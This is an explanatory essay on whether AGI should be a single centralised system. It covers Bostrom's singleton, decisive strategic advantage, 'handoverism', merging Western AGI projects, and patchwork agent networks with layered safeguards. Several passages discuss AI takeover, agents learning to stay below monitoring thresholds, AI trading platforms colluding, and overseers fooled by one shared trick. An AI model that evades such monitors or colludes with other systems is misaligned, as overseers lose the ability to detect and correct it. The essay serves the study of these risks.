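# Should there be a single, centralised artificial general intelligence? The case against it and the replies

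## What "a single AGI" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Some plans for developing it would leave one system, or one owner, far ahead of all others. Supporters hope that a lone system could end arms races and keep dangerous rivals from appearing. Critics object that it could fail all at once, that its owner would have too much power, and that the owner's control over it might be partly an illusion. People use "single" in at least three senses, which makes the debate needlessly hard to follow: one design, one holder and one authority.

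### The basic terms

Researchers define AGI slightly differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person instead. By either definition, an AGI is about as capable as one person, and one person is unlikely to be able to take over the world. The arguments about a single AGI are therefore mostly about what such a system could become, or what a very large number of copies of it could do.

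Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times faster.

They also note that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, or running copies, acting in parallel. This makes AIs hard to count, because an operator can copy a program together with everything it remembers, and identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. Whether a million copies are one AI or a million is partly a matter of convention. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a standard so high that it hardly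 matters whether an individual or a collective meets it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or good aims more generally. These aims can conflict. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, distinguishes intent alignment, where the AI takes only actions its operator would approve of, from value alignment, where it follows an impersonal system of values. An intent-aligned superintelligence would give its power to whoever operates it, while a value-aligned one might overrule its operator, so the choice between them affects who ends up in charge.

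### One design, one holder, one authority

A monolithic system is one integrated AI that does everything itself, rather than many specialised systems working together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most methods for making AI safe assume AGI will arrive in this form, as one agent built by one institution that can test and correct it before release. Their alternative is "patchwork AGI", general ability that arises from a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. This idea concerns technical structure and doesn't specify who owns the agents.

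A separate literature on centralised projects deals with ownership. A centralised project is one organisation that develops and holds the most advanced AI, however many models it runs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers, among other questions, whether such a project would end the pressure to race. Its answer is hedged, partly because teams inside the project could keep racing each other. A merger of laboratories might well leave several competing designs within one organisation.

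"A single AGI" can mean one design or one holder, and either can exist without the other. If rival firms run a million copies of the same model, any flaw in the model is present in every copy, but no firm can give orders to a competitor's copies. A state might instead own a hundred models that separate teams have built along different lines. A flaw in one model need not be present in the rest, but one government decides what all hundred are for.

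Real arrangements could be harder to classify. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* describes a project that trains the most powerful models and then licenses many companies to fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses). Customers would see many competing companies, but the project could presumably still revoke their licences, and the essay's concern grows with the number of places where one party has that kind of control. The number of brands is therefore a poor guide to how many parties are in control. Counting agents to find out how many designs exist is just as unreliable because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the members of an agent network may all be copies of one base model.

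The remaining sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government would not meet this definition if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

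Bostrom's concept of a singleton is very loose in other respects. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. A self-enforcing set of norms could also qualify. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can detect who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code can spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although it has no ruler or headquarters. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

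So a singleton does not require AGI, and it "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Borretti uses the word more narrowly, for a value-aligned AI that itself rules, and uses "The World State" for a human operator who rules through an intent-aligned AI. Bostrom's definition covers both, but the distinction matters because the outcome depends on the AI's values in the first case and on the operator's character in the second.

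| Case | One design? | One holder? | One authority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million copies of one model, run by rival firms | Yes | No | No |
| A hundred different models, all owned by one state | No | Yes | Only if no other state can resist it |
| One project that licenses its model to many sellers | Yes | Largely | No |
| A democratic world republic that polices many different AIs | No | No | Yes |
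| One superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart | Yes | Perhaps none | Yes |

### How one system could pull ahead

The usual explanation for why one system would end up in front has several steps. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, sets them out as numbered propositions. According to this explanation, machine intelligence is easy to improve, so it improves at an accelerating rate. This gives the leading system a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses to determine the fate of humanity.

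The chain depends on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Genewein and colleagues list several forms this could take, including AI that writes better learning algorithms, runs its own experiments or produces better training data. They expect the largest effect if AI could do all AI research without people.

The advantage of a head start depends on how capability grows. Suppose it grows exponentially, doubling every T months, and the leader is L months ahead of an otherwise identical follower. The leader is then always 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, which makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

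Growth could also be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with capability. In the simplest case, capability at time t is proportional to 1/(t* − t) and becomes infinite at a finite date t*. If a follower is on the same curve but L months behind, the leader is 1 + L/(t* − t) times as capable. This ratio grows without limit as t approaches t*, so even a one-day lead eventually becomes overwhelming.

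Nobody expects growth to become infinite. Genewein and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then flattens as a finite system meets its limits. Even fully automated research would have to wait for training runs, experiments and new chips. Once the leader has slowed down, a follower can catch up. The formulas also assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but publication, theft or key staff leaving would shrink the gap. Recursive self-improvement would produce one winner only if the doubling time were much shorter than the lead and there were enough room to grow before progress slowed.

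A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described it as sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and Branch Points to Future Machine Intelligence* (2023) sets a more precise test, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2025) describes the obvious way to use such a lead, which is to stop all other AI programmes by threat or military force and so make a temporary lead permanent.

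It is doubtful that history contains any real examples of a decisive advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men overthrew two empires. Others replied that disease had greatly weakened the empires and that many local allies had joined the Spanish. A later commenter pointed out that an AI could recruit human allies too. The group also discussed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945. The United States did not use it to seize the world and become a singleton, and one participant doubted that it could have, given how much territory and industry the Soviet Union had already lost and survived.

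In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to start taking theirs. But he accepted that a very fast jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the value of AI research changed abruptly. The argument therefore depends heavily on speed and surprise, and less on "intelligence" than it seems to. *Don't Fear the Reaper* includes the related complaint that Bostrom never defined intelligence in a measurable way.

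### What each objection attacks

The single-point-of-failure objection is that when everything depends on one system, one flaw, accident or attack can bring everything down. It applies most directly when "a single AGI" means a single design. *The Gathering Swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, contrasts this with distributed AGI, where other parts can compensate if one malfunctions. Copies of one model could compensate for a power cut in one data centre, but not for a fault in the model itself, however many firms were running it.

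The political vulnerability objection is that whoever holds the only advanced AI could abuse it, or lose it to someone worse. It applies to any single holder, even one with many different models. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the holder may well be ruthless, because an organisation with ultimate power attracts fierce internal competition for that power, and ruthless people tend to do well in such competitions.

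The objection from illusory control is that possessing a superintelligent system does not guarantee being able to direct it. It challenges the inference that if only one party holds the system, that party is the single authority. A government might own the only superintelligence on Earth and find that the machine was in control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point early, writing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

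Bostrom conceded in the original note that a single authority is risky even with no AI involved, because "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state ruins its economy today, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this.

A remedy for one kind of singleness may therefore do nothing about another. If a dominant AI company is broken up into five firms that all run the old company's model, power is spread out but the firms still share the model's flaws. Ordering the company to build five different models instead would address the shared flaws but leave the power with one company.

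### From Good to the present dispute

The idea began with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". At a NASA symposium in 1993, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. In one of them, large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, so almost from the start there was a version of the idea that did not depend on a single machine. Bostrom introduced the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, judged in the 2005 note that Earth-originating life would more likely than not form one eventually, and added the concept of a decisive strategic advantage in 2014. By 2024 the argument had reached national security policy. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, holds that superintelligence will give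 a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. In an essay quoted in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that democracies might turn their lead in AI into a durable advantage. The dispute has since moved inside the companies. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three endgames to employees, including one in which a single firm disables everyone else's chips, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *All Watched Over*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with Altman, includes a warning that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were calling on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence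 gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

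## The case for a single system

Defenders of a single system mostly accept that it would be dangerous, but they think many powerful rival systems would be more dangerous. Some of their arguments are for a single authority over the whole world, while others are only for the West having one AGI project instead of several.

### Problems that rivals cannot solve

Bostrom favours a singleton, provided it is a good one, because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve. The standard example is an arms race. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a weapon. Each scores 3 if neither builds, 1 if both do, 4 if it alone builds and 0 if only the other does. Each rival scores one point more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3. If a third party can take two points from anyone who builds, each rival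 scores one point less by building, so neither does. The rivals could write that penalty into a treaty themselves, but someone would have to enforce it against a state that no longer wanted to comply. A singleton could do so, because by definition nobody can defy it for long.

Bostrom's list also includes the risk that rival powers expanding into space might burn up its resources in a race to claim them, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts if there is no singleton. Evolution might also take humanity's descendants somewhere nobody would have chosen, and a singleton could change which traits competition rewards. Bostrom's point about inequality makes the danger of concentrated power a reason to set up a central authority early. A state or small group that got far ahead through superintelligence could harm everyone else or take most of the resources, whereas a singleton that already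 existed could share the gains more fairly.

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, rather than a huge bureaucracy that meddles in everything. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone. It could deliberately keep many different societies going so that they would not all stagnate together. This version is hard to argue against because it keeps most of the variety critics want and removes only the means of fighting over it.

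The argument is weaker on whether enforcement must come from a single authority. Bostrom noted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that only nine states had nuclear weapons seventy-three years after Hiroshima, partly because of treaties and efforts against proliferation. No singleton imposed those. But there were 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, so the record hardly proves that rivals can manage by themselves.

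Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton by force could do great harm while its opponents are still strong, though trying to prevent one could also do harm. A catastrophe might build support for creating one peacefully, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

### If anyone could destroy civilisation

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains a second argument, about individuals and small groups more than states. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

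The main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them the secret. The American government could have banned nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would have spent their time working out why. Even without a leak, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would probably have become politically possible only after a few cities had been destroyed, and some people would have hidden theirs. In the optimistic version, people end up living under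 constant surveillance, without glass or electricity.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
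- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people and states are self-interested, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction. Someone who dislikes surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a region.

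Changing everyone's motives would be very hard, so the practical remedies are better policing and global governance. The policing would have to catch nearly every offender in every country, because one unpoliced territory could be enough for a disaster. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against mass destruction by individuals would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, and that in some scenarios this would have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. Waiting for evidence is therefore risky, because the first proof of a black ball might be the disaster itself. Other kinds of black ball, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, would call more for governance than for policing.

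Powerful AI models could help people make such weapons. Hadshar and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, note that keeping AI out of the wrong hands matters more if AI enables technologies that strongly favour attack over defence. If thousands of independent parties held such models, some might well belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Bostrom treats that as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter defends Bostrom against the charge of simply advocating mass surveillance, quoting a passage in which he treats the case for surveillance and global governance as roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world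 hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

There are also partial remedies that need no world authority. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Even global surveillance would not have to run on one AI. If the argument works, it supports a single authority, which could use many different systems.

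### Letting an AI decide

Some defenders of a singleton would have a well-aligned AI run it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal for what such an AI should aim at. The proposal starts from the fact that people's instructions are a poor guide to what they want. For instance, a patient might ask for a drug without knowing that it would poison them.

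LessWrong's short reference entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what people would choose if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. The AI would do this for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and act on them, so its programmers would not have to write down the correct morality or impose their own.

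In a 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky answered the worry that this would put an outside ruler over humanity. He argued that the AI, if it worked correctly, would simply put an approximation of humanity's collective wishes into effect. Those wishes might include changing the procedure or replacing the AI with something else, so the scheme need not lock in permanent rule by a machine.

But this case depends heavily on the condition "if the AI worked correctly". Nobody could check that by comparing the AI's predictions with the wishes of humanity's wiser selves, because those selves do not exist. These idealised people might also still disagree, for example about religion or how much risk to take. The AI would then have less agreement to act on, and the case for letting communities decide for themselves would be stronger.

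In 2026 a blunter version of the idea, called "handoverism", caused a public row. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes moving to San Francisco and finding that many people saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that it was "not my preferred outcome" but still much better than everyone dying, and that there seemed to be no other option once superintelligence existed.

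The essayist Scott Alexander defends handoverism on its merits. Handoverists put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: 'Handoverism'* that Alexander distinguishes this view from successionism, which holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Alexander sketches five versions of handoverism, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, which Teslo takes to be Alexander's favourite, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit once they are convinced that it is fully aligned.

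According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), proponents often compare AI to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Likewise, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, they consider it irrational, and perhaps unethical, to refuse to hand over control.

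The analogy works better for single tasks than for the direction of a civilisation. Regulators can compare millions of car journeys, and a passenger who dislikes the results can go back to driving. Humanity would have no earlier handovers to study and might be unable to reverse this one. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what role most people's consent would play.

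Others accept handover because they think they have no choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this a "silent consensus" in the industry, in a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, anyone who refuses to defer to it becomes less competitive, and that beyond some level of capability people cannot control it anyway. It proposes deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to take over safety research and strategy, and that are not scheming against their makers.

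In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes the idea but finds every alternative worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. That exception matters because the argument from inevitability assumes that somebody will build it.

Parekh reports that Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the laboratories. This estimate seems to be an impression from conversations, not a survey result. Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

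The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now publicly reject the handoverist view. After Mills reported that it was common inside Anthropic, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Williams does not believe the denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) also rejects the view, and gives human control as a reason for the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman want.

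Handing over power does not by itself require a single system. A "Parliament of Angels" sounds like several AIs, and Redwood Research discusses deference to AIs in the plural. To get from handover to a single AI, defenders would have to use the coordination argument again and show that several well-aligned AIs with different owners would still end up in races that none of them wanted.

### A lead to spend on safety

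The remaining arguments are more modest. They support merging the West's AGI projects into one, which would leave projects elsewhere in place.

A project's lead over its closest competitor limits how long it can slow down without falling behind. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese project. It can spend two months on safety before it loses first place. If the two American companies merge, they can spend nine months, and pooling their chips might give them even more time. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival. Slowing down then could reduce the risk of an AI takeover and leave more time to guard against coups and the spread of dangerous models.

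Alexander supports a related plan, which he calls "plan C", that doesn't involve a merger. The companies that care most about safety would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could. They would then work on its safety and release it just before more reckless companies caught up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that in practice this amounts to an openly domineering plan to win the race. Both plans rest on the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", who must therefore get there first. If several companies believe this about themselves, the plan speeds up the race when it was supposed to buy time. A merger would at least avoid that problem within the West.

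Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and governments could slow a race between separate companies by regulating them. Competition also creates incentives that can improve safety, and a merger would remove these along with the harmful ones. Rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

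Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. In the example above, suppose that pooling chips adds three months to the lead, making it twelve. If China responds by merging its own projects and gains five months, the lead falls to seven, two months shorter than it was originally. Hadshar and Davidson think such a response is plausible, and that China might even centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States. The merged American project could also lose time to bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

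Even a longer lead would help only if the project used it to slow down and do safety work. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to order a pause at the crucial moment.

### Fewer places to steal from

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers stored in files, so a thief who copies the files has the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects, and probably the best protection the government could provide. This would make it harder for criminals and hostile states to obtain dangerous capabilities. Better security would also strengthen the safety argument, because a lead is of little use if a competitor can steal the model.

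Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that the motive to steal them would be stronger. Putting the West's most advanced AI in one place would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before the project's defences were ready. More people and buildings would also give attackers more ways in, so if the merged project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it could be more exposed than all of them together. The government could also provide strong security to several separate companies, or require it of them.

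These effects might balance out differently for different thieves. If theft becomes harder, weaker attackers will drop out first. China has some of the most capable attackers, and in a race it would have an especially strong motive to steal. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralising is more likely to limit the spread of dangerous AI to other parties than to stop China from stealing it.

### One Western project or several?

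Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because of the power it would give to one project and the government behind it. They are very uncertain about this, and call their comparison a rough research note.

They expect a merger to bring only small benefits. China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the weights, so merging would not make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first or greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They also think that having several projects is better than defenders of a merger suppose, because regulation could control the worst of the racing between Western companies and the projects could be secure enough.

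Various findings would change their minds:

- Only a centralised project turns out to be able to protect its models well enough.
- Regulation of several competing companies fails, which is quite possible in such a new field.
- China cannot speed up as much as the United States, perhaps because it lacks computing power, so that a merger really does lengthen the American lead.
- Someone designs a single project that reliably shares access to its AI and cannot easily stage a coup. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing design.
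- The risk of an AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, is large enough to outweigh the risk from concentrated power.
- The best version of a centralised project becomes politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects turn out to be bad.

Different estimates of takeover risk probably explain much of the disagreement. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% has more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for a safer transition. But they would still need to show that merging makes the transition safer, and its effect on China leaves this in doubt.

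Some people favour a merger because they think centralisation is inevitable and want to start designing a good version now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would be sensible if centralisation were inevitable, but they doubt that it is. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. Governments will want to be involved, but they can work through defence contracts and partnerships with private companies. The most serious possibility is that the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage once AI automates AI research. Hadshar and Davidson think that outside oversight and rules requiring the leader to share access to its technology could make this very unlikely if governments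 implemented them well.

They also think that the number of projects matters less than how well they are run. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly or an organisation with real checks on its power, and several projects could operate under good regulation or bad. But the good versions of both depend heavily on a competent American government. A government that could not regulate five AI companies would probably struggle to run one very powerful project.

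## The case that general intelligence will come from many systems

Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from many AI systems that divide work among themselves, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. People debating whether to merge AI projects assume instead that each project is trying to build one very capable system. If general intelligence does come from many systems, a government that wants to control "the AGI" may find no single system to control, and a laboratory that tests its models one at a time could miss a network of them becoming generally capable.

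Their view includes both a prediction that AGI will be plural and a recommendation that it should be. What developers build and customers pay for is evidence about the prediction. The recommendation depends on whether a plural system would be safer or fairer, so it could be right even if the industry is heading towards a single system.

### Intelligence as a set of services

Drexler (2019) set out the best-known early version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He starts from the fact that people want AI for the services it provides, such as translating or driving. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Under Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), services would cover nearly every task, including developing new services, which is what makes the whole collection general. If existing systems can build a machine for each new job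 on request, nobody needs a machine that can already do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) therefore describes the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", as filling the role of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

Drexler argues that recursive improvement doesn't require a machine that improves itself. AI lets people automate human tasks bit by bit, and because AI research consists of such tasks, AI will gradually automate it too and speed up progress. One program might search for better network designs while another prepares training data and a third tests the results. Together they would improve the technology without any of them having to rewrite itself.

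A translation service could be superintelligent and still limited. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry. But its job would be to turn one text into another, and training that rewarded both quality and efficient use of computing power would push it to apply its knowledge only to that. Drexler writes that well-optimised components of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". The developer could also test a finished translator thoroughly before release, because it would not keep changing itself.

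Drexler argues that a group of systems need not act like a single agent, even if each member is perfectly rational, because members can compete and criticise each other. For example, several systems might propose designs for a spacecraft while others look for faults in them. This is his reply to the common fear that a superintelligence would steer the whole future towards one goal.

Drexler acknowledges that this world would carry risks. Services could help people with bad intentions or make products more addictive, and a group of services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. Services could also build the dangerous agents that Drexler considers unnecessary, and the 2019 report concedes that somebody will probably build AGI "unless actively prevented". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* says that Drexler's more recent writing does not claim that agentic systems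 are impossible either.

The slides call the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler thought it fortunate that developers were already on the safer path, since they would be more willing to follow it. But if they leave that path, the recommendation loses its main practical advantage.

### How a patchwork could form

The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is a more recent relative of CAIS, concerned mainly with general ability that nobody planned. It could emerge in roughly these steps:

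1. Individual models have uneven skills. A model might solve hard scientific problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones.
2. Developers surround models with scaffolding, which is software that gives them tools and guides them through a task. Scaffolding for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others, so agents become specialised.
3. Shared communication protocols let agents find one another and pass work along.
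4. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, combines their skills. Agents might also manage without one by buying skills from each other.
5. Eventually the network can do nearly everything a person can, although none of its members can.

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then summarises the results.

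Cost is the main reason to expect general intelligence to come from many systems. Suppose the best general model charges $1 a task, while a cheaper model charges 5 cents but can handle only 90% of tasks. Giving 100 tasks to the best model costs $100. A router that sends 90 to the cheaper model and 10 to the best one reduces the cost to $14.50. Tomašev and colleagues think savings like this will create demand for countless specialised agents, and describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. The savings depend on whether the router can identify the hard tasks. But those tasks still need the expensive model, and the cheaper model could be a smaller generalist rather than a specialist.

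The speed of the change would depend on how hard it is to connect agents and put them to work. If this stays difficult, the network will remain sparse, but if common standards make it almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better orchestrator might even produce a sudden jump by making better use of existing agents. People could also be part of the patchwork. A network that set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

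Because general intelligence might emerge gradually, with no obvious moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues would track growth rates as well as thresholds. They suggest watching whether networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Other signs would be groups of agents completing increasingly complex tasks, new collaborations that produce new kinds of ability, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

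### Safeguards for a network

Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade with each other inside controlled markets, with four layers of protection, rather than letting a patchwork grow by itself.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Sets the rules under which agents deal with each other | Restricted access to the outside world; identities tied to legal owners; automatic halts when activity surges |
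| Baseline agent safety | Sets a minimum standard for each agent | Resistance to manipulation; a reliable way to stop an agent and every subtask it has delegated |
| Monitoring and oversight | Looks for dangerous behaviour by groups | Searches for emerging intelligence cores; human overseers with power to intervene; tools for tracing the cause of an accident |
| Regulation | Brings in outside authority | Legal liability; insurance; limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate |

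Some of the market rules would work through prices. If an agent fills a shared database with repetitive material, every other agent's searches get slower and less accurate. The market could therefore charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for something new. An agent that wanted a high-stakes job might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or carelessly.

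Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch messages and payments more easily than they can interpret the inside of a model. But there may be too many transactions for people to check, and capable agents might learn to stay just below any alarm threshold, so some triggers would have to be secret. Careful agents could also lose customers to faster, less careful ones unless buyers would pay more for certified safety.

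Several layers protect better than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the trading agents and the AI overseers all run on the same model, a trick that fools one may fool the rest. The market also needs central institutions to register agents and enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture these institutions and use them as weapons. A single party could then control the whole market, even if it contained thousands of agents.

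### Institutions for people and machines

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the prediction more confidently. They consider the idea that a single vast mind will improve itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", based mainly on evidence from evolution, human groups and the workings of reasoning models. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, as billions of people work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent that met a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could divide its own subtask in the same way.

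In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method, people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, which relies on roles and rules. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury may do, whoever fills those roles. Agents could have similar roles, with limits that do not depend on each agent's character.

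They also want AI systems to check one another as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for unfair effects on particular groups. A court's AI might judge whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would also check public ones, and people would keep roles throughout. Without such systems, they warn, a financial regulator would have to send business graduates with spreadsheets to catch colluding AI trading platforms.

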